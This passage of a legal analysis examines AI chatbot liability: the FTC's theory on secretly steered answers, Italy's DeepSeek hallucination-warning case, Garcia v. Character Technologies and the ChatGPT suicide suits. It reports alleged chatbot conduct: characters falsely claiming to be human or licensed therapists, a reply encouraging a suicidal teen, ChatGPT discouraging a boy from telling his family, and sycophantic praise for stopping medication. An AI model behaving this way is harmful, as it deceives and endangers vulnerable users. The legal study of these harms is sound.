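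Sayyed has similar doubts about the slogans. Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, the agency may read an implied claim directly from an advertisement only if the claim is reasonably clear. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as surveys or copy tests, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they took it to mean. The FTC instead derived one promise for a whole industry from several companies' marketing. The 90 percent figure may show that people rely on the answers, but it is weak evidence of how they think developers train the models.

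The best reply to ICLE is that the warnings it lists do not tell users that a developer has given a chatbot a goal other than answering well. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes implies that it is meant to give good answers and sometimes fails. Similarly, a financial adviser who warns that forecasts can be wrong has not disclosed a commission on the fund they recommend. The FTC itself acknowledges that AI systems are presented only as striving for accuracy, so it does not need to prove that anyone promised perfection.

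This reply supports the principle but not the FTC's broad version of it. The agency would still have to prove what a particular company led its users to expect. Sayyed suggests limiting the theory to checkable claims, such as that a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to avoid. Suppose a company advertises that its shopping assistant ranks products only by quality, but instructs the model to favour brands that pay. The FTC could prove that case from the advertisement and the system instructions, without deciding which product is best. For advice about a marriage or a judgment on a disputed historical question, there may be no single correct answer against which to measure distortion.

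ICLE also relies on competition, since users can compare chatbots and leave one they find slanted. It notes that Google quickly revised its chatbot in 2024 after public criticism of ideologically charged false outputs. Those outputs were conspicuous, but a user who asks for a summary of a tax rule or a medical study may have no way to notice that the developer has tilted it. Discussing a possible unfairness claim, Sayyed observes that having alternatives is not enough if the practice is undisclosed and hard to detect.

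### The First Amendment objection

ICLE's other major argument rests on the First Amendment, which restricts government control of speech and has no general exception for falsehood. The Supreme Court refused to create one in United States v. Alvarez (2012), the case of a man who had lied about receiving the Congressional Medal of Honor. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as expression, and warned against government efforts to correct an imbalance in private speech. ICLE argues that selecting training data and setting rules for a model's outputs involve the same kind of editorial judgment. Some lower courts have said that search engines exercise such judgment.

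Whether that protection extends to chatbots is less settled than ICLE suggests. Sayyed notes that the Court did not decide the status of AI training and outputs in Moody, and that Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised AI as an open question. The issue also came up in Garcia v. Character Technologies. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not.

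The shopping assistant case would probably survive this objection. Governments have more freedom to regulate false advertising than other speech, as ICLE accepts, and the violation would lie in the company's claim about its product. The company could correct the claim without changing the model. A case against a chatbot for giving a politically slanted account of history would be much weaker, because the FTC would have to decide what an unslanted account looks like. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the proposal would have the agency decide which outputs are accurate enough. It also fears that the proposal's vague wording would let officials informally pressure developers.

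The FTC's choice of examples makes its position harder to defend. They include adjusting answers for equity, to avoid disparate impact or to fit "left-wing ideology", while refusals for cybersecurity are exempt. Sayyed points out that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers users away from what they asked for. The exemptions may be sensible, but the agency would need evidence that people expect safety refusals and do not expect the other adjustments. Without it, a judge could conclude that the FTC objects to a viewpoint. The agency's evidence that secret distortion happens is also thin, and weaker than it would accept from an advertiser. According to Sayyed, the central factual support is one Fox News report about remarks by an Anthropic employee.

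### DeepSeek and the missing warning

The Italian case avoided most of these problems because it did not depend on anyone's intention or politics. The Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM) enforces both competition and consumer law in Italy. According to the decision that closed the case (AGCM, 2025), it opened proceedings against two DeepSeek companies on 2 April 2025 under the Consumer Code's articles on unfair and misleading practices. It alleged that they had not told users clearly enough about hallucinations.

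DeepSeek had not promoted its chatbot with advertising campaigns in Italy, and the service was free, so there would have been little basis for an FTC case like the one against Workado. The AGCM was concerned about an omission, because people who did not understand that the chatbot might invent things could not make an informed choice about whether and how to use it.

DeepSeek gave two main answers. The first was that no company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations, and that DeepSeek was already reducing them by using varied training data and letting the model consult outside sources when it answered. The second was that it already warned people. A line below the chat box read "Generated by AI, for reference only", and a similar line appeared in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.

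The AGCM found the old notice too general. It did not mention errors, and it appeared in English even when someone in Italy typed a question in Italian. DeepSeek offered four sets of changes, to be made within 90 days and kept indefinitely:

- A permanent Italian banner below the chat box tells users always to check the answers because they may contain inaccuracies. The same warning appears on the registration page, above the button that creates an account.
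- A further notice in Italian appears inside answers on sensitive subjects.
- DeepSeek translates its full terms of use into Italian, including the part on hallucinations, and links to them from the banner.
- The company works to reduce hallucinations by filtering out poor training data, tuning the model on specialised questions and answers, and giving it access to current and authoritative sources.

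The AGCM accepted the package on 16 December 2025. It considered the new banner more effective because of the word "always", the explicit mention of inaccuracies, and the colour, font and size. The warnings and translations alone would have been enough to meet the complaint. The authority welcomed the technical work as an addition, but its account of that commitment includes no target for reducing the error rate.

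Italian regulators have not settled which of them should handle such cases. The communications authority, AGCOM, declined to give the AGCM the opinion it requested. AGCOM considered DeepSeek a kind of search engine and therefore subject to the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. The AGCM disagreed, and typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. AGCOM reserved the right to take its own action.

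On 30 April, the AGCM announced in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) that it had closed two similar investigations by accepting commitments from the companies. One concerned the French developer Mistral, which said that it already advised users to verify answers and to consult experts on health, legal and tax questions. The other concerned NOVA AI, a service run by a Turkish company that gives access to several chatbots. Its operator also agreed to explain that the service is only a shared interface and does not combine or process the chatbots' replies. In all three cases the authority did not find that the company had broken the law, so other developers can see what satisfied the AGCM but not whether a court would have required it.

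### Whether a warning is enough

The FTC and the AGCM agree that a company can prevent deception by telling people the truth, but that a token disclaimer is not enough. The FTC's proposal applies its usual distrust of fine print to steering. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), a company may not bury its disclosure of steering in the terms of service. The disclosure must dispel the idea that the system is designed to give the most accurate answer, and must be more prominent and persistent the more it contradicts what users expect.

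DeepSeek's old line would probably fail that test, since users would hardly learn from "for reference only" that an answer may be invented. The new banner is a much better warning about accidental errors, but it would be no defence to a charge of steering, because users who read that answers may be inaccurate still do not learn that the developer has steered the answers towards a purpose.

It is less clear that such a warning changes what people do. The FTC took its 90 percent figure from a March 2026 Forbes article, whose headline attributes to Anthropic the finding that 91 percent of users do not fact-check AI. Anthropic tells users in its terms of service to confirm answers independently. If the figure is even roughly right, that instruction has had little effect. But this is weak evidence about banners, because few people read terms of service, many answers do not need checking, and the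 figure does not compare users who saw a prominent warning with those who did not.

A proper test would randomly assign people to a chatbot with or without the banner, plant some false answers, and count how many each group accepted. It would also count the correct answers each group rejected, since a warning that makes people distrust everything is not much use. The AGCM cited no such results in its reasons for accepting DeepSeek's banner. It judged the notice by its wording, language and appearance.

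A banner that never changes is of doubtful value because it looks the same under a correct answer and an invented one, so users cannot use it to decide which answers to check. The extra notice on medical, legal and financial answers is better targeted, but it too appears whether or not the answer is right. Krook observes that labels may deepen users' trust in a chatbot, which is another reason to measure their effect before relying on them.

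Warnings can also leave users worse off in a later dispute. After the Air Canada case, Barry Sookman foresaw the defence that the user's reliance on the chatbot was unreasonable, and a banner telling people always to check its answers strengthens that defence. The banner also doesn't protect other people about whom the chatbot says something false. Of DeepSeek's four commitments, only the technical one would reduce the number of false answers, and the AGCM would have closed the case without it.

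## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a chatbot treated as a product

In the cases discussed so far, people lost money or risked relying on false information. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after ten months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users chat with characters generated by a language model. The defendants were the app's developer, Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The case never reached trial, but it produced an early ruling on whether a chatbot is a product and whether the First Amendment protects its output.

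The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit before the two sides had exchanged evidence. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they support a plausible legal case. The facts in the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, dated 21 May, are therefore Garcia's allegations, which no court has tested.

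By that account, Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone, and he quit his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages with the character, and died that day.

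### When an app is a product

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Florida's courts follow a legal standard that does not define a product and gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts also generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. In one case Judge Anne Conway cited, an appeals court would not apply strict liability to the ideas in video games and films that had allegedly led a young man to kill.

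Conway relied on decisions that separate an app from the messages it carries. In one, a person hit by a Lyft driver sued the company, alleging that its app distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from any idea it expressed. In a case against the dating app Grindr, a magistrate judge issued a recommendation that similarly distinguished users' messages from the company's decision not to use age detection, but the parties ended the case before the recommendation became a ruling.

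In her complaint, Garcia objected to what the characters said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

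She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. This is the weakest step in her reasoning, because everything a language model generates depends on how its developer designed it. If a sentence counts as a design defect whenever a different design would have prevented it, the exception for ideas and expressions would never apply.

The negligence claim raised a separate problem because Florida law ordinarily imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide, except on someone who has taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Conway agreed that this exception did not fit, but applied a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and can control it, must take precautions. She wrote that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public. She also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed, because Garcia said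 she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers.

### The First Amendment defence

The company's main defence, which would have ended the case if accepted, was that the characters' messages were speech and that its users had a First Amendment right to receive them. Garcia replied that the company could not invoke other people's rights. Conway sided with the company on this point, because courts often let a seller defend its customers' rights when a restriction on the seller would cut off their access to what it sells. In 1976, for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge a law that barred sales to young men but not to women of the same age.

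The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that video games are protected speech because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with a virtual world. Conway replied that the company had not explained how its characters were similar in those respects.

Conway found more help in Justice Barrett's separate opinion in Moody v. NetChoice, the social media case. Barrett reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position. She was less sure about a platform that has a language model remove whatever is "hateful" and lets it decide what qualifies. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech"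 at that stage of the case.

Conway did not hold that the output was unprotected, and the company could have raised the defence again with evidence about how its model worked. The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, but she refused in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she said the case would go forward even if the appeals court disagreed with her.

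### Google as a component supplier

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia's case against Google rested on its history with the app's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, who had worked there on LaMDA, an early conversational language model. According to the complaint, Google declined to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety policies, after employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into such a system's words. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November to found Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

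Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. Conway said it would not be enough that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had described publicly. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model had been invented and first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app's design, and that the app could not have run without Google's specialised chips. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed.

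Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the developer. The claim required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, which she inferred Google could have had from its own research into LaMDA's dangers. It also required substantial assistance, which does not include routine services. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that Twitter did not aid the Islamic State by letting its members use a platform open to everyone. Conway considered Google's position different because Google had tailored its cloud services to one customer's needs.

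In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman objected to both rulings. He noted that at this early stage the judge could not consider anything Google or Character Technologies had done since 2021 to fix the problems that employees had raised. He also feared that any developer that lets other businesses build on its model could become strictly liable for what those businesses make. Developers might then offer only their own chatbots, which would concentrate the industry further.

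That fear goes beyond the facts of this case, since few suppliers have employed their customer's founders, supplied its computing power and later licensed its model. But the first of Florida's two rules does not require a close relationship. If a developer's tuning gives a model a dangerous tendency, and a business uses the model unchanged in its own app, an injured person could argue that the component was defective when it left the developer. This theory would allow claims against the model's developer, who was not a party to the Air Canada case, but only for the kinds of injury that product liability covers.

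### The deception claim and the claim that failed

Florida's UDAP law requires a private plaintiff to show a deceptive or unfair practice that caused actual damage. Garcia pointed to characters that insisted they were real people, and to others that the app presented as psychologists or therapists. Conway accepted both as adequate allegations of deception, but found a link to Sewell's injury only for the characters that claimed to be real. Garcia had alleged that Sewell believed those claims. He had also talked to a character described as a licensed therapist, but she did not allege that he believed it was licensed.

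Conway permanently dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida, such a claim usually requires offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's conversations took place through a screen. Even if the conduct had been outrageous enough, it was directed at Sewell and not at his mother, who was not present and did not know about it. Conway let the remaining claims go forward, including one that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves with Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. The founders could still contest the court's jurisdiction over them after further fact-finding.

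### Where design ends and expression begins

A missing age check is the clearest example of a design choice. The company can add one without changing what any character says to adults, so a claimant can easily describe the safer alternative. Goldman objected that the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking one. A month after the order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material. That decision does not cover general-purpose chatbots, but it rules out Goldman's broad claim that the First Amendment forbids all online age-check requirements.

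A persona that claims to be human is harder to classify. Character.AI showed an ellipsis while a character was supposedly typing, and the characters stuttered and said "uhm". The ellipsis is part of the interface, but "I am a real person" is dialogue, and Goldman regards such lines as part of the entertainment, not as marketing. The claim is still closer to a false label than to a line in a novel, because it is a factual statement about what the customer is using, and the company could have prevented it without suppressing any idea. According to the complaint, many characters made the claim when asked whether they were human. Repeated reminders that a character is software would spoil a story, but the company could have told all its characters to answer that question honestly outside the story.

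A claim based only on a single harmful sentence, by contrast, would be about words and should fail under Conway's test. In their last exchange, for example, Sewell wrote of coming home to the character, and the character encouraged him to do so. Nobody at the company wrote that reply, which could have come from any love story and was dangerous only because of who was reading it and what he had written before.

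A lawyer would therefore plead a pattern that shows a missing safeguard, for instance that the app kept role-playing with users who had talked about suicide when it should have stopped. To prove this, the lawyer would have to show the jury actual conversations and argue about which ones the app should have interrupted. Goldman calls the line between defects and ideas "illusory" because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He is right about the proof, but the distinction still limits what a claimant can demand, because a court can ask whether the proposed fix is a general safeguard or a ban on a particular idea. The answer will be easy for age checks and often disputed for filters on conversation.

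### The critics and the plaintiff's reply

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group that supported the company's request to appeal, made the broadest attack on the order. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) begins by saying that nobody claims rights for the chatbot itself. It argues that the developer expresses itself by choosing the training text and tuning the model to produce the answers it wants, and that users express themselves through their prompts. FIRE accepts that people can argue over whose speech the result is, but maintains that arranging words into an intelligible message is plainly speech. Goldman also thought the judge was clearly wrong to doubt that the output is speech.

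FIRE's strongest argument is that if the output were not speech, the government could, without any constitutional limit, forbid chatbots from criticising officials or make them leave inconvenient facts out of a history lesson. EFF raised a similar concern in a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology. FIRE also pointed out that people already sue AI companies for defamation, which requires a false statement, and a statement is speech.

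FIRE also relies on a long line of decisions in which courts refused to hold broadcasters, publishers, game designers and musicians liable for the effect of their work on a susceptible person. In 1979 a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that television violence had led a boy to imitate it. In April 2025 a federal judge in Illinois took the same approach to a suit over allegedly addictive video games. The players said the companies could have fixed the addictive features without changing any content. The judge compared this argument to ordering authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers and then saying that the order did not involve free speech.

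Garcia argued that the output was not speech because no one intended to express anything by it. Conway thought this was the wrong test, since courts look for an intended message when deciding whether conduct such as flag burning counts as expression. Several groups on Garcia's side made a more modest argument. Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) opposed dismissing such a novel case before the parties could establish the facts. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, also urged the court not to dismiss the suit.

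FIRE is probably right that a chatbot's sentences count as speech for some purposes, but that would not necessarily have decided the case, although FIRE assumed it would. The older decisions concerned works that reached everyone in the same form, whereas a character on Character.AI replied to one boy, using what he had just written. The law already treats speakers differently when they address a particular vulnerable person. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence. Her case depended on her own state of mind, which a model's developer would not share, so the comparison does not establish liability. But it does show that a court could accept that the output is speech and still let a jury hear the claim. The missing age check would be even easier to separate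 from any message.

According to Goldman, the First Amendment argument went badly partly because the company chose to rely on its users' right to receive speech instead of its own right to publish. It may have done so to be able to deny being the publisher in a later defamation suit. This left the judge with speech that had no identified speaker. The company also had to defend a boy's right to receive the messages that had allegedly harmed him, which made even Goldman uncomfortable.

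### The settlements

The parties settled before any of this was decided. Clare Duffy of CNN reported that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with all the remaining defendants, who had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public. The newspaper Dawn reported that the settlements were in principle, and that the parties still had to finalise them and the courts still had to approve them.

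No jury considered whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and nobody established what Google knew. No appeals court ruled on the First Amendment defence. Other judges can follow the order, but a ruling by one federal trial judge does not bind them. In practice, the order means that a claim like Garcia's can survive a motion to dismiss if the lawyer pleads it as a complaint about design. The company then faces demands for its internal records, which give it a strong reason to settle. The families suing over ChatGPT have also pleaded design defects.

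### The FTC's inquiry

In September 2025, while Garcia's case was still going, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The seven were Character Technologies, Alphabet, Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC acted under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies approve characters, test for harm before and after release, make money from users' engagement, enforce age limits and inform parents.

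Answers to these questions could supply some of the evidence that the settlements kept out of court, but the process is slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its staff report until September 2024. In March 2026 the agency was still studying companion chatbots. Such a study produces only a report, so the FTC would have to open a separate case to obtain an order against any of the companies.

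### The states and the bankruptcy

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement filing. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. According to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*, the complaint alleges that the app exposed children to sexual content and self-harm, lacked effective age checks and filters, and misled parents about the risks. Kentucky is seeking an injunction, civil penalties and the company's gains from the alleged violations. It also brought claims under its data protection law. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* explains that the state accused the company of reusing people's data to tune its model.

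Several other states were investigating the company and tried to negotiate terms with it, but the talks failed. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action alleging that a character had presented itself as a licensed doctor. In a licensing case, the board should not need to prove that a particular user believed the claim and was harmed by it, as Garcia would have had to.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It cited litigation and regulation among the causes, but its running costs were a much larger problem. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes the figures from 404 Media's report on the court papers.

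Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general gave notice that any sale of the business must address safety and privacy, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists the conditions they wanted, including age checks that do not rely on the birthdate a user types in, the removal of characters posing as doctors or therapists, crisis safeguards, and a chance for users to delete their data before the sale. Most of these are design changes that a successful product liability suit might have prompted, but the states were seeking them in bankruptcy court, where the main concern is paying creditors.

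In November the states objected to the planned auction, which covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, Duncan (2026) wrote for Oregon's justice department that a buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data.

The company announced the auction result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney will pay $20 million for assets that include a licence to some of the technology. The company says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This answers only part of the states' objection, because they believe the company recorded many minors as adults during the years when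 it did not properly check ages. The company's ban on open-ended chats for minors also depends on correct ages. It adopted the ban voluntarily, and a new owner could drop it. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

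## The injury lawsuits over ChatGPT

Garcia settled without a verdict on whether a chatbot's design can cause a death. The suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT raise the same question, and 33 of them were before one judge in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### Raine v. OpenAI

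Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April, aged 16. According to their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. The parents allege that it gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

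The original complaint makes seven claims. Two rest on strict liability and two on negligence, and under each theory the parents allege both a defective design and a failure to warn. The fifth claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled families about safety and broke state laws against encouraging suicide and practising psychology without a licence. Adam paid for a monthly subscription, and that small loss of money lets the family seek an injunction requiring age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and the deletion of models trained on minors' conversations without proper safeguards. The last two claims are for wrongful death, which covers the parents' own loss, and a survival action, which covers what Adam could have claimed had he lived, including his suffering before he died.

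The complaint focuses on GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Its memory feature, on by default, saved personal details and used them in later replies. The parents allege that this made the chatbot seem to understand Adam better than any person could, but that OpenAI had not designed the system to treat those accumulated details as a sign of danger. They also criticize the chatbot's humanlike manner and sycophancy, which they say OpenAI intended to keep users talking. By their count, Adam eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with it.

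The parents argue that a safer design was feasible because ChatGPT already refused to reproduce whole copyrighted books, so OpenAI could also have made it stop when a user talked about suicide. Those refusals show that OpenAI could build a hard stop, but a request for a book's full text is much easier to recognise than suicidal intent. Ending a conversation abruptly might also leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to, whereas refusing to reproduce a book does no harm. A chatbot that stopped discussing suicide methods but kept offering help would be a stronger alternative to put before a jury.

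The parents also allege that the safeguards failed in long conversations, citing OpenAI's own published test results. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on refusing self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but 73.5 percent in tests with several rounds of conversation, which OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. The two tests used different questions, so the gap cannot be attributed to length alone. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the post also listed safeguards the company hoped to improve.

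According to the complaint, Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present a competing model. It alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted longer. The short testing period matters more to the negligence claims and to the request for punitive damages, which requires proof that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety. It is not itself a design defect, since a hastily tested product may be safe. The parents would still have to show that longer testing would probably have found the problem and led OpenAI to fix it. Longer testing might have made no difference if the tests consisted mostly of single questions.

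The family's later filing, *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, adds the allegation that OpenAI loosened the model's rules on suicide in the year before Adam died. This could be more damaging than the claim about testing, because removing a safeguard is a deliberate act and the earlier rule is an existing alternative design.

### Causation, misuse and the terms of use

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but wrote that a full reading of the chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told ChatGPT he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it.

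The earlier risk factors do not defeat the claim on their own. In California, the defendant's conduct need only be a substantial factor in the harm, and a company can be liable for making an existing danger worse. But the risk factors make it harder to prove what would have happened without the chatbot. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. California makes exceptions, for instance where the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to end their life.

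The hundred referrals could help either side. They are evidence that a safeguard existed and often worked. The complaint does not deny that some replies mentioned crisis services, but it calls these mentions perfunctory and alleges that the conversation then continued. If a jury accepts that account, each referral also shows that the system had detected the danger and could have done more.

OpenAI also pleaded misuse, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use. These required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, though lesser fault by the user can reduce the damages. A teenager confiding in a chatbot is hardly extraordinary, and the complaint quotes Altman as saying that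 teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". A term that prohibits a particular use also suggests that the company had foreseen it.

The defence based on the terms is no stronger if they are treated as a contract. California lets minors cancel most contracts they make, and Adam's parents had not agreed to these terms on their own behalf. The defence would be stronger against an adult who disguised a request to get past a safeguard. Even then, the claimant could reply that a safeguard is badly designed if a simple pretext can defeat it.

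### The April 2025 update under the risk-utility test

Sycophancy is the design choice with the best public evidence, because OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it soon admitted was too sycophantic. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users quickly posted examples of the model's extravagant praise, including praise for a decision to stop taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI changed the system instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on the 28th, which took about a day.

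OpenAI explained the cause in a post on 2 May. It had added a new signal to the model's tuning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them. The company believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, and none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead, and later called this the wrong decision.

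On the risk-utility test, the update's design would be hard to defend, but tracing an injury to it would also be hard.

Excessive praise is harmless to most people, but it can be dangerous for someone who is delusional, manic or suicidal. In its post, OpenAI acknowledged the risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a rare reaction would affect many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, but it shows how many vulnerable people a change in the model's manner could reach.

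A claimant could point to the previous version as a very clear alternative, since OpenAI had been running it days earlier and restored it in about 24 hours. Keeping it would have done little more than delay the update's improvements, such as more recent information. OpenAI could also have removed the new signal and tuned the model again, or held the launch until it had a test for sycophancy. Either option would have taken staff time and computing power, but far less than developing the model.

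*The disadvantages to users.* Users who tested the update liked it, and OpenAI could argue that warmth is part of what makes a chatbot useful. As evidence, it could point to August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. The Raines could cite the same protest as evidence of the dependence they allege. The previous version was already friendly, though, so the update added little benefit. A jury weighing these factors could well find the update defective.

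In California the claimant must prove that the design caused an injury before the company has to justify the design. Adam Raine died 13 days before the rollout of the GPT-4o update began, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. The complaint uses it only as a source of admissions, quoting OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Someone who was harmed, or whose delusion began, during the four or five days the update was in use would have a better claim. But most of the suits describe months of conversation, and a lawyer would have to separate the update's effect from the rest.

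The Raines must therefore prove that GPT-4o was too sycophantic even before the update. This is much harder, because the safer alternative described above is presumably the version Adam was using when he died. They would need to show that OpenAI could have tuned the model differently at the time. GPT-5 is some evidence that it could have, since OpenAI reported that the new model cut sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent in testing. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after Adam's death, and could argue that the method was not ready earlier.

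An expert could partly test causation by replaying a user's messages to both versions many times and comparing the replies. The comparison becomes less reliable with every turn, because a different reply would have led the user to write something different. It also could not show whether the user would have lived. A jury would have to infer that from the chat history, the user's health and other events in their life.

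### The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco

In November 2025 seven other claimants asked California's courts to assign their cases and the Raines' to one judge. Four of the seven cases concerned deaths, and the other three came from people who said ChatGPT had harmed them psychologically. Their lawyers argued that the cases all involved the same version of the same product and that OpenAI would probably raise the same defences in each.

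OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over a killing in Connecticut. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The group had grown to twelve by then. The proceeding is officially named Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431). According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

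In a coordinated proceeding, unlike a class action, each claimant keeps a separate case with its own facts and damages, but one judge manages the exchange of evidence and decides the legal questions the cases share. This saves the families from each paying to question the same engineers, and saves OpenAI from conflicting orders. But it delays the first family to sue, because Murphy's order paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

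Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the cases. In July 2026, there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number could soon reach 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Swift expected the litigation to last for years. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the claimants, filed four more suits with its partner firms in October.

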